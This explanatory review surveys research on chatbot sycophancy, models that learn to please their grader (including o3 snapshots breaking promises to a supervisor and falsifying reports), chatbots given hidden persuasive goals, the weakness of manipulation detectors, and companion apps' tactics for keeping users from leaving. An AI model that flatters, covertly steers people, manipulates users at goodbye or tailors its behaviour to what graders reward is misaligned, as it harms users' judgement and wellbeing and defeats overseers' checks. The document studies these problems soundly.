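A premature goodbye shows the same process in a real product, where training reinforced a behavior that correlated with approval and that nobody had asked for. It hardly counts as manipulation, and it is the opposite of what companion apps do to keep people talking. Two other findings are more worrying. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users are probably more emotionally exposed than when they ask for a recipe. The reward model also sometimes gave appropriate refusals lower scores, because people rarely put a heart on a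 reply that turns them down.

The best-known failure of this kind came from an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had recognised the problem, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

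OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. In its later account, OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases. This was an early assessment by the company responsible, and it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

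Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which looked good, and gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users. Their approval was a poor check for sycophancy, because users will rate a model favourably if it has learned to say what they like, even when it is bad for them. OpenAI has since called the decision wrong and promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release.

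The problem continued after that update. Cheng et al. (2026) found that AI models affirmed the actions of people asking for personal advice 49% more often than human respondents did. They also ran experiments comparing the effects of sycophantic and more critical replies. In one, described by Fortune (2026), 800 people discussed a conflict in their own lives with a chatbot and then wrote a letter to the other person. Those who received sycophantic replies were less likely to apologise or admit fault, more convinced that they were right, and more eager to use the model again.

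An earlier version of the research, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% higher. Those replies also made participants less willing to repair their relationships, so a developer who trained a model on such ratings would get more replies with that effect.

Sycophancy does not obviously manipulate someone who asks for reassurance and knowingly gets it. But Fortune quotes Dan Jurafsky, one of the study's lead authors, as saying that people don't notice how self-centred and dogmatic the flattery makes them. It also reports his view that the replies affect people even when they recognise the flattery. If he is right, users can see the tactic and still miss its effect on their judgement. That seems close enough to impaired reasoning to count as manipulation, at least where the chatbot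 endorses something the user would reject on reflection.

Evidence from everyday use supports the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that the conversation might distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem was severe potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. At that rate, an audit of 100 random conversations would find no such case at least 90% of the time.

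Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. People who leave ratings may not be typical, and the classifiers measured potential harm, which is easier to see in a transcript than actual harm. But some users returned to say they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft appears can't reflect later regret. The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it did not reliably discourage the problematic ones. They acknowledge that some people may want to defer to an AI system.

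### Models that learn to please their grader

So far, training has produced habits, such as agreeing, encouraging or saying goodbye. A model might instead learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and supplying it. The grader is the program, person or other model that scores its outputs. A model that has learned this strategy is hard to detect, because it behaves just like one that does what its developer intended as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

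In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. They took snapshots of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run aimed at capability, with no safety training. They then trained two copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewarded completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish.

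The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty. The figures for the early snapshot were 40% and 24%. The late snapshot's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader than the early snapshot's did. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

Later snapshots might just absorb documents better, or defer more to everyone. To check, the researchers repeated the procedure with trivial coding-style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, and added users and European law as sources of those preferences. The grader's influence grew over the training run, though unevenly across tasks. The balance between the other parties changed comparatively little, which suggests that training had made the model more sensitive to graders in particular.

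The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the snapshots were not finished products. The grader was a program, so the study doesn't show that chatbots seek their users' approval. But Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model trained on people's preferences in conversation may be most sensitive to what earns reward in that setting.

If that happened in a model trained on user approval, the user would be its grader. The model might then try whatever it predicted would win over the current user, not just the flattery that had worked in training. It would also be harder to correct, because penalising a tactic might only teach the model that graders dislike that tactic, and the model could do well on a safety test by recognising what the test rewards.

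## What happens when a chatbot is given a goal it hides from the user

When a model learns to manipulate during training, nobody knows exactly what its goal is, so it is hard to tell how much that goal affected users. In four recent experiments with more than 14,000 participants in total, researchers avoided this problem by choosing the hidden goal themselves and randomly assigning some participants to a comparison group. The effects ranged from very large to almost zero, and much of the difference seems to come from what each experiment compared the hidden goal with.

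### Purchases, personal problems and everyday questions

The smallest experiment, reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found the largest effects. Its 233 participants each worked through three invented situations. Some chose between purchases, such as fitness trackers, and others chose how to handle personal problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that might not exist, one that cost more than the budget, and one with a low price but an expensive subscription. The harmful ways of handling a problem were avoiding it, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the options on a ten-point scale, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

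The chatbot was always GPT-4o, with one of three sets of instructions. The neutral version was told to act in the user's interest. The second version had the hidden goal of steering the user to one particular harmful option, which scored 100 points, while another harmful option scored 50 and the best one scored nothing. The third version had the same goal and a list of manipulative tactics from psychology research. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option or to the best one.

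| Chatbot | Purchases: to harmful | Purchases: to best | Personal: to harmful | Personal: to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different rates of harmful purchases, 35.8% with the neutral chatbot and 62.3% with the hidden goal alone. Depending on the figures used, the hidden goal raised the rate by roughly 26 to 33 percentage points.

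The effect is huge, but the setting made it easy to produce. People were choosing for an imaginary user, among products without brand names, and lost nothing by choosing badly. The neutral chatbot also gave useful advice, moving nearly a third of purchase decisions to the best option. The gap between the chatbots therefore includes both the effect of bad advice and the loss of good advice, so someone who would otherwise have asked nobody might lose less than the gap implies. On the other hand, Sabour and colleagues excluded people who reported physical or mental health conditions, so the sample may have left out some of the people most at risk.

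Shen and colleagues used questions closer to what people ask chatbots every day. Their 1,035 participants, from the US and UK, each picked a question, such as whether to start investing. They then gave a 0 to 100 rating to a related statement, such as the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. They rated it again after five to ten turns with GPT-4o.

The study compared six chatbots. Two had a hidden harmful goal, two had a hidden prosocial goal (one that serves the user's wellbeing), and two were neutral, presenting pros and cons and leaving the decision to the user. One chatbot in each pair had the user's questionnaire answers. Before each reply from a chatbot with a hidden goal, the software drew three tactics at random: an emotional one, a social one and one that worked on attention. The model could use one of them or none.

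The odds that a person moved towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the chatbot had a harmful goal. This supports the idea that a hidden goal can influence people in ordinary conversations. The overall movement was modest, however, with ratings across all six conditions rising by 3.3 points on average and a median shift close to zero.

Shen and colleagues also report an average shift of 15.7 points in either direction, so a person who moved 15 points away from the chatbot's goal counts the same as a person who moved 15 points towards it. The average also includes people who talked to a neutral chatbot and people who didn't put the slider back in quite the same place. A replication in which 115 people talked to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced nearly the same figure, 15.8, so the amount of movement doesn't seem to depend on GPT-4o. Neither figure measures the effect of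 the hidden goal.

### How much a chatbot adds to one-sided reading

People regularly see one-sided information, such as advertisements and campaign leaflets. To test whether a chatbot with a hidden goal sways people more than such information does, Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group cards that also favoured one side.

The participants lived in the UK, the US and India. Each one considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. About a third of them read the cards. The others talked for at least five turns with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side. For half of these people, the model was also told to use manipulative tactics. For the other half, it had the same goal but was told not to invent information or deceive anyone.

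The researchers reported their results as odds ratios. Take the people who initially preferred the fund that the chatbot or the cards argued against. Of those who read the cards, 153 switched to the other fund and 282 didn't. Of those who talked to the chatbot with instructions to use tactics, 327 switched and 175 didn't. The odds ratio is

(327 ÷ 175) ÷ (153 ÷ 282) ≈ 3.44

The switching rate was 65% after the chatbot and 35% after the cards. An odds ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot did no better than the cards.

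In the table below, "changed sides" refers to people who began on the side opposite the chatbot's. "Strengthened" refers to people who began neutral or on the chatbot's side and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. An asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

| Outcome | Chatbot's instructions | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
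| Strengthened | Goal and tactics | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
| Strengthened | Goal only | 1.39* | 3.53* | 0.73* |
| Changed sides | Goal and tactics | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
| Changed sides | Goal only | 1.83* | 3.05* | 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | Goal and tactics | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | Goal only | 1.25* | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Committed some of their own bonus | Goal and tactics | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |
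| Committed some of their own bonus | Goal only | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.02 |

The chatbot looks most powerful in finance and weakest in health, partly because the finance cards it was compared with were less persuasive than the health cards. Among people who started out neutral or in agreement, 17% strengthened their view after reading the finance cards, compared with 58% after reading the health cards. The health cards were written as reviews by ordinary users, which may have been more convincing than the opinions of financial analysts. The chatbot that had only a goal strengthened the views of 42% of this group in finance and 50% in health, so it did worse than the cards in health even though it strengthened views more often there. Among people who began on the other side, it changed more minds in finance.

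Effects on behaviour were mostly smaller than effects on belief. In finance, 52% of people who read the cards put some of a small bonus into their chosen strategy, compared with 60% and 62% of those who talked to the two versions of the chatbot. Some people were still evidently willing to use a little of their own money to act on what they had read in the chat.

Results also varied by country, with India differing significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For instance, Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves on policy and health, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. An average over all three countries could therefore be wrong for each of them.

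### More tactics, but little more effect

If manipulative tactics change people's minds, a chatbot that uses more of them should change more minds. In the policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues had another model check every reply for eight tactics, including false urgency, appeals to fear and pressure to conform. That model found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal.

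Despite this large difference in tactics, no outcome in the policy studies differed significantly between the two chatbots, and only one of the four outcomes in finance did. In health, however, the instruction to use tactics made people more likely to change sides. The goal-only chatbot may have been a weak comparison there. Participants found both health chatbots repetitive and not especially helpful, and the researchers suggest that the model's safety training on medical topics made the conversations less engaging.

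The tactics seem to have had a small effect. In the table, the chatbot instructed to use them has the higher odds ratio in eleven of twelve comparisons and ties in the other, although the comparisons share participants and so aren't twelve independent pieces of evidence. In the policy studies, for example, about 49% of people who began on the other side changed sides when the chatbot had those instructions, and 46% when it didn't.

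Sabour and colleagues' finding that the goal alone worked as well as the goal with a list of tactics needs similar caution. Each of their six groups had about 39 people making three decisions each, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The ratings suggest the two may differ, because adding the list produced a larger effect on how people rated the purchases and a smaller one on how they rated ways of handling personal problems.

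The chatbot that had a goal but no list of tactics also had the user's personality scores, and its instructions were to reason about the user's emotions and vulnerabilities and choose a strategy before replying. The experiment therefore shows that a list of tactics adds little when a model already has instructions to look for weaknesses, but not that a goal works without tactics. GPT-4o's training text presumably included a lot about sales and persuasion. So an operator who wants to manipulate people needs no knowledge of psychology, and a ban on requesting particular tactics would do little to stop an operator who states only the goal.

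It's also possible that much of the effect didn't depend on the tactics. People may have asked an apparently knowledgeable assistant which product to buy and followed its clear recommendation. Most participants found the chatbots helpful. For purchases, 97.5% said so of the neutral chatbot, 86.8% of the one with only a hidden goal, and 78.9% of the one with the tactics. If misplaced trust explains most of the result, the chatbots' influence was more like a salesman's lie to a trusting customer than an attack on an emotional weakness.

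Adding the tactics may have made the chatbot's hidden goal easier to notice. Without being asked, 28.9% of the people who discussed purchases with the chatbot that had the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the chatbot with only a goal and nobody for the neutral one. In conversations about personal problems, the figures were 9.7%, 8.1% and 2.5%, but the differences were not significant. The tactics there may have been harder to notice because they were more pleasant. The chatbot with the tactics tried to make the user feel good in 45.8% of its replies about personal problems and 29.8% of those about purchases, where it more often used diversion and urgency.

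Participants in the policy studies seem to have noticed even less. They rated both chatbots about 4.2 out of 5 for helpfulness, and rated the one told to use tactics only slightly less balanced than the other, at 3.5 compared with 3.7.

Some tactics may backfire. Akbulut and colleagues found that people were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to move when it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on sources of information such as the media. But the model may have appealed to guilt only after the user had started to resist, in which case the resistance would explain the appeal. The researchers also didn't adjust for the number of correlations they tested, and they revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. An experiment that randomly assigned individual tactics would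 better show the effect of each one.

### Why detectors fail to predict belief shift

One way to police manipulation is to have software flag suspicious language in transcripts. Shen and colleagues tested whether such software can also identify the conversations that influence people most. They had a model score the conversations using prompts from four earlier research projects on manipulation, deception and persuasion, then compared the scores with how much each person's belief shifted in either direction.

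Nearly all the scores were useless for predicting the size of the shift. A method from research on manipulation in film dialogue had a correlation of −0.022 with it, one for courtroom transcripts had 0.039, and a score for truthfulness had 0.004. The only significant correlation, 0.137, came from a rating of how persuasive the conversation was overall, not how manipulative it was. That correlation corresponds to about 2% of the variation in how the shifts ranked.

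This may be partly because tactics are hard to label. When Shen and colleagues had two trained annotators check a sample of replies, the two gave the same label to only 55% of them. The model that Akbulut and colleagues used to find tactics matched experts' labels on about 95% of clear examples, but human raters' labels on only 57% of difficult ones. Labels this unreliable will correlate weakly with belief shift even if the tactics have a large effect on beliefs.

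A more basic problem is that a message's effect also depends on who reads it. "You'll regret it if you wait" might alarm one person and irritate another, but a detector that scores the sentence gives it the same score both times. Even a very manipulative conversation won't move people who have already made up their minds, while a single plain recommendation may be enough to persuade people who had no opinion.

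Shen and colleagues therefore had four models predict each person's final rating directly from the transcript, the statement and the initial rating. The correlations between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, with GPT-4o doing best. Adding the person's profile clearly helped only one of the four models.

These figures aren't directly comparable with 0.137, although they look far better. The predicting models had each person's starting point, which is informative by itself because someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but can fall much further. The researchers also compared the predictions with both the direction and the size of each shift, but compared the detectors' scores mainly with its size.

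The predictions were also poor in absolute terms. GPT-4o's were off by 14.3 points on average. Predicting that nobody would change their mind would have been off by 15.7 points, the average size of the shift. Without the profiles, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 did slightly worse than this baseline. A company could perhaps use such a model to decide which conversations to review first, but not to establish that a chatbot had influenced a particular customer.

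When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with models simulating users, the chatbot instructed to use manipulative tactics used them in 64.5% of its replies, about twice as often as with real people. A developer who tested only on simulated users could therefore overestimate how often its chatbot uses these tactics, and would still not know how they affect people.

Detectors are still useful. If bypassing someone's reasoning wrongs them even when the attempt fails, then a guilt appeal is worth detecting whether or not it works. But a low detector score is not evidence that a conversation did not change the user's beliefs.

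### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these experiments, the researchers arranged a conversation on a set topic. An operator with a hidden political goal usually can't do that and has to wait for the user to bring up the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this more realistic condition in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that, over eight weeks, covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A comparison group used an ordinary chatbot. The third group also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation openly aimed at persuading them.

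The eight weeks of covert argument moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to about 21 percentage points.

Other research has also found that open persuasion has a large effect. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, and were nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations. But researchers had set up those conversations too. Velez and colleagues conclude that such experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

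This is strong evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly change a population's politics. It's better evidence than the argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in studies, its effects should be visible by now. Covert influence might leave few visible traces. A randomised experiment can detect influence that nobody notices, and one with 3,160 people would easily have detected an effect as large as that of the open conversation.

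However, hidden arguments could still be persuasive to the people who encounter them. The average covers everyone who had the covert chatbot, presumably including people who rarely or never discussed the policy. Suppose the topic came up for one person in ten and the covert arguments moved those people by 0.34 standard deviations. The group average would be 0.034, even though the hidden arguments had worked about as well as the open conversation. The open conversation also came after the eight weeks, so its effect probably had less time to fade.

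The average is the relevant number for someone worried about an election, since a chatbot that seldom gets to make its case is not much of a threat. Even then, a 1-point shift across an electorate could decide a very close vote. The average doesn't show what a hidden goal does to a user who keeps returning to the subject.

It is also debatable whether the covert chatbot was manipulating people. Its users could inspect and reject its arguments, as in rational persuasion, but they didn't know somebody had set it up to argue against their views. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about hiding a goal than about exploiting a psychological weakness.

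### Whether money and personal advice are different from politics

A person who has supported a policy for years has probably heard the arguments against it, and may see it as part of who they are. Few people see an index fund that way. So a chatbot with a hidden goal may well influence financial decisions more than political opinions.

An experiment described in Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) suggests that a chatbot with a hidden goal can do users a lot of harm. The 3,700 participants chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When the chatbot had instructions to promote the worse fund, the share who chose the better one fell from 64% to 34%.

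While people who change their minds about a policy may have heard a good argument, no sound argument about returns could favour the worse fund, so the people the chatbot persuaded must have misunderstood something or trusted it too much. But telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference, so the chatbot's success doesn't seem to have depended on hiding that interest.

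The experiments that covered several subjects also suggest that people are easier to manipulate about money. Sabour and colleagues found that, averaged over all three chatbots, people switched to harmful purchases in 49.4% of cases and to harmful ways of handling personal problems in 32.2%. They suggest that people may trust an AI system's apparent objectivity about products but rely more on their own intuition about emotional problems. In the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the chatbot given only a goal changed the minds of 62% of people who began on the other side in finance, compared with 46% on public policy. But the funds were invented, so people's opinions about them were probably easy to change.

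The gap between the 1 point from eight weeks of covert political argument and the 30 points from the index funds doesn't show that money is thirty times as risky as politics. Most of it may come from whether researchers arranged the conversations or people started them themselves. The people choosing a fund all had a decision to make and a chatbot to consult about it, whereas the covert political chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up. When Velez and colleagues set up a political conversation, opinion moved by 21 points.

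That is less reassuring outside politics. Most people probably don't often discuss a particular economic policy with a chatbot, but they ask a shopping assistant what to buy nearly every time they use it, often just before they pay. A lonely user may talk about loneliness every evening. The arranged conversations may be a fair model of uses like these. None of the four experiments tested a hidden goal over several weeks of shopping or personal advice, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

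### How long the effects last

The three laboratory experiments measured people's beliefs and choices soon after the conversation, and the researchers then told participants about the hidden goal. Telling them was the decent thing to do, but it meant the researchers could not find out whether the effect would have lasted.

There is some evidence that AI conversations can have lasting effects. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports research in which an AI system tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. People became less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the conversations showed no sign of strengthening anyone's attitudes. This seems to conflict with the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues, in which the chatbot strengthened views more often than the cards did. However, the measures differ, since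 a person can move from 60 to 85 on a scale of agreement without feeling any surer. Lower confidence is also not necessarily harmful, because some people are too sure of their politics to begin with.

Repeated use might also make people easier to influence. Sabour and colleagues noticed that people dealing with personal problems became somewhat more likely to switch to a harmful option over the three situations. The trend narrowly missed statistical significance, and three short conversations in one study are weak evidence about the effects of using the same chatbot for months.

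Lasting harm is harder to measure than lasting belief. Participants in the laboratory experiments risked a small bonus at most, and the funds and products didn't exist. Velez and colleagues followed people for longer, but they measured opinions about a policy, not whether anyone was worse off. Researchers can't ethically wait to see whether a hidden goal leads someone to lose savings or friendships, so evidence of such harm will probably have to come from products that people already use.

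## How companion apps keep people from leaving

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, and millions of people use them. Many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so the company usually gains when people stay longer. This gives it a reason to care about the moment a user decides to stop.

Users often say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, as they rarely would to a video app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper, searched past conversations for 60 common ways of saying goodbye. These appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. Among the longest conversations, the rate passed 50%.

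A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave and gives the chatbot one more turn. Politeness then makes leaving harder, because people consider it rude to walk away while someone is still talking.

### What the apps reply

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. They held 200 short conversations with each app, using GPT-4o to write the user's side. After four exchanges, they sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the app's reply. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative and sorted the manipulative ones by tactic, identifying six.

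The rate of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. The researchers included it as a contrast because it focuses on wellbeing and its owner is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Its result shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but Flourish differs from the other apps in too many ways to conclude that the profit motive explains the gap.

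De Freitas and colleagues do not determine whether the tactics came from training or from developers' instructions, or whether the designers know how common the tactics are. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. A character that somebody wrote as a jealous lover may object to a goodbye without the company encouraging it. That explanation fits Replika less well, because Replika gives each user a single supportive companion.

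### What the replies do to people

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of these replies by having 1,161 US adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral farewell or a reply that used one of five tactics. People could then leave at once or continue for up to ten more minutes.

The table shows what they did next and each tactic's share of the manipulative replies in the audit. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which people rated, from 0 to 100, how inclined they would be to quit an app that replied this way. An asterisk marks ratings significantly above the neutral one.

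| Reply to the goodbye | Share in audit | Further messages | Further seconds | Inclined to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: the chatbot "grabs" the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74* |
| Pressure to answer: "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60* |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
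| Neediness: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70* |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Every tactic the researchers tested kept people talking longer than the neutral farewell did. The hook increased the number of messages more than 14-fold, partly because people sent almost no messages after the neutral farewell. It added about three messages and 82 seconds.

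The design probably made some of this effect easy to produce. A pop-up told participants to say goodbye, so they hadn't decided to leave on their own. The neutral farewell also closed the conversation, whereas the hook promised something people could get only by writing back. None of the comparison replies asked an ordinary friendly question, so it isn't clear how much of the effect depended on manipulation.

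Hooks were the most effective tactic but far from the most common one in the apps. If companies had carefully tuned their farewells to keep people talking, hooks would presumably have been more common. This is only weak evidence against deliberate design, because the experiment tested a single sentence for each tactic.

### Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment

De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt after the chatbot's reply. If people had stayed because they were enjoying themselves, the replies would be harder to call manipulative. The researchers used mediation analysis, which tests whether a reply changed a feeling and whether people who felt it more stayed longer.

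Curiosity helped explain why people continued chatting after the hook. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which is consistent with short, irritated replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect. Guilt may have had no effect simply because people had known the chatbot only briefly.

A further experiment with 1,160 people compared the hook with a neutral farewell after 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The hook worked equally well after both. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, this is good evidence that the hook caused the rise in curiosity.

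It is weaker evidence that curiosity is what kept them there. The part of an effect that passes through a feeling is

indirect effect = (change in the feeling) × (extra time per point of the feeling)

In the 15-minute group, the hook raised curiosity by about 15 points, and each point was associated with about 0.4 seconds of extra time. Curiosity therefore accounted for only about 6 seconds, although the same hook had added 82 seconds in the first experiment. People also rated their feelings after they had finished talking, so some may have inferred from having stayed that they were curious.

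Politeness may explain some of the rest. The researchers read 250 of the first experiment's conversations in which people had written at least one more message. About 43% of these people replied politely, including one who offered to come back after 8 pm when the chatbot tried to restrain them. Three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

### What manipulation costs the company

The ratings in the table's last column came from 1,137 people who read a short exchange with a fictional app. Neediness and restraint made people most inclined to quit, to warn others about the app and to think someone should sue the company. The hook had no significant effect on any of these, so the tactic that kept people longest also seemed to harm the company least. However, the participants were only imagining themselves as users, and someone who has confided in a companion for a year may be slower to quit.

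In an interview with Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas says people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation when an app uses this kind of hook. In his own experiment, however, readers rated the hook as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, though they didn't hold it against the company. They were judging someone else's conversation while answering questions about manipulation, and may have been less alert in their own. Noticing the manipulation does seem to help, since *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a summary for a later talk, adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they perceive an intent to manipulate.

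### A tactic in plain view

Anyone can see that a reply like "Please don't leave, I need you!" is an emotional appeal. But users see only the replies to their own goodbyes, so they may take the appeal for a quirk of their companion when it is a pattern across the whole app. They may also miss its commercial purpose, because the message is about the chatbot's supposed feelings and doesn't mention the company's income.

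Users may also misjudge how the tactic affects their behavior. One participant answered the chatbot with "You can't stop me". That person probably felt they were resisting, but the reply continued the conversation and added to the engagement that the company measures. A polite user may think they stayed out of kindness, and they may be right, but the tactic works by using that kindness.

A companion app that promises "one more thing" to keep someone from leaving exploits curiosity, as a novelist does by ending a chapter on a cliffhanger. Few people would call the cliffhanger manipulation. The app's tactic seems worse because it comes after the person has said they want to stop, and because the "one more thing" may not exist. Still, losing 82 seconds is a small harm, and whether companion apps do serious harm depends on what happens over months.

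### Loneliness over months

The best evidence of benefit comes from short experiments. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier research, which found that companions reduce loneliness, apparently because people feel heard. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse*, a review on an app company's website, reports that a short session eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a survey of students who used Replika. About 90% reported loneliness, and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. The survey can't show how they would have felt without the chatbot.

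Longer studies are less encouraging. Moen describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and loneliness predicted heavier use. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that also found links in both directions. Chatbots may be displacing friends, lonely people may be turning to chatbots for company, or both. Another event, such as a divorce, could also increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

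SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which the users who confided most in their companions had the lowest wellbeing, especially if they had few people to talk to. The article treats confiding in a chatbot as the cause, but the correlation alone doesn't show this, because miserable people have more to confide and those without friends have fewer alternatives.

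Randomised studies could separate these explanations, but few have lasted longer than a day. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* discusses one that ran for several weeks and found short-term relief for some users but more loneliness and emotional reliance among heavy users. Participants partly chose how much to talk, so the result for heavy users is still a correlation.

### Attachment and addiction

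A user can be fond of a companion, or rely on it for comfort, without being addicted or attached in the psychological sense. Dolan reports on a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, that applied strict definitions of attachment and problematic use to 12 studies of robots and chatbots. Attachment requires wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, using them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffering when separated from them. Problematic use involves losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or continuing despite real harm.

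The review concluded that the studies showed meaningful bonds but had not established either true attachment or a distinct addiction. Either may still exist. The review was not exhaustive, and the records of its original search were lost. Many of the studies also couldn't have settled the matter because their measures are poor. The scoping review on mental health harms notes that some questionnaires researchers devised themselves may confuse emotional dependence with relying on a chatbot for practical tasks, while others cover emotional attachment but don't measure signs of dependence.

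Other researchers are more willing to discuss heavy use in terms of addiction. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating it as a possible behavioural addiction. A study reported by Neuroscience News analysed hundreds of users' accounts of their experiences and found signs of addiction such as damaged relationships and failed attempts to quit. These accounts suggest that some people lose control of their use, but they don't show how many do or whether the app's tactics were responsible. The farewell experiments don't settle this either, since they lasted minutes and participants had just met the chatbot. By contrast, about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

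### Conversations that reinforce delusions

Some of the more alarming reports concern delusions, false beliefs that a person holds firmly despite the evidence. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Jared Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages in chat logs from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved discussions of whether the AI was sentient. Dupré (2026) reports in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic.

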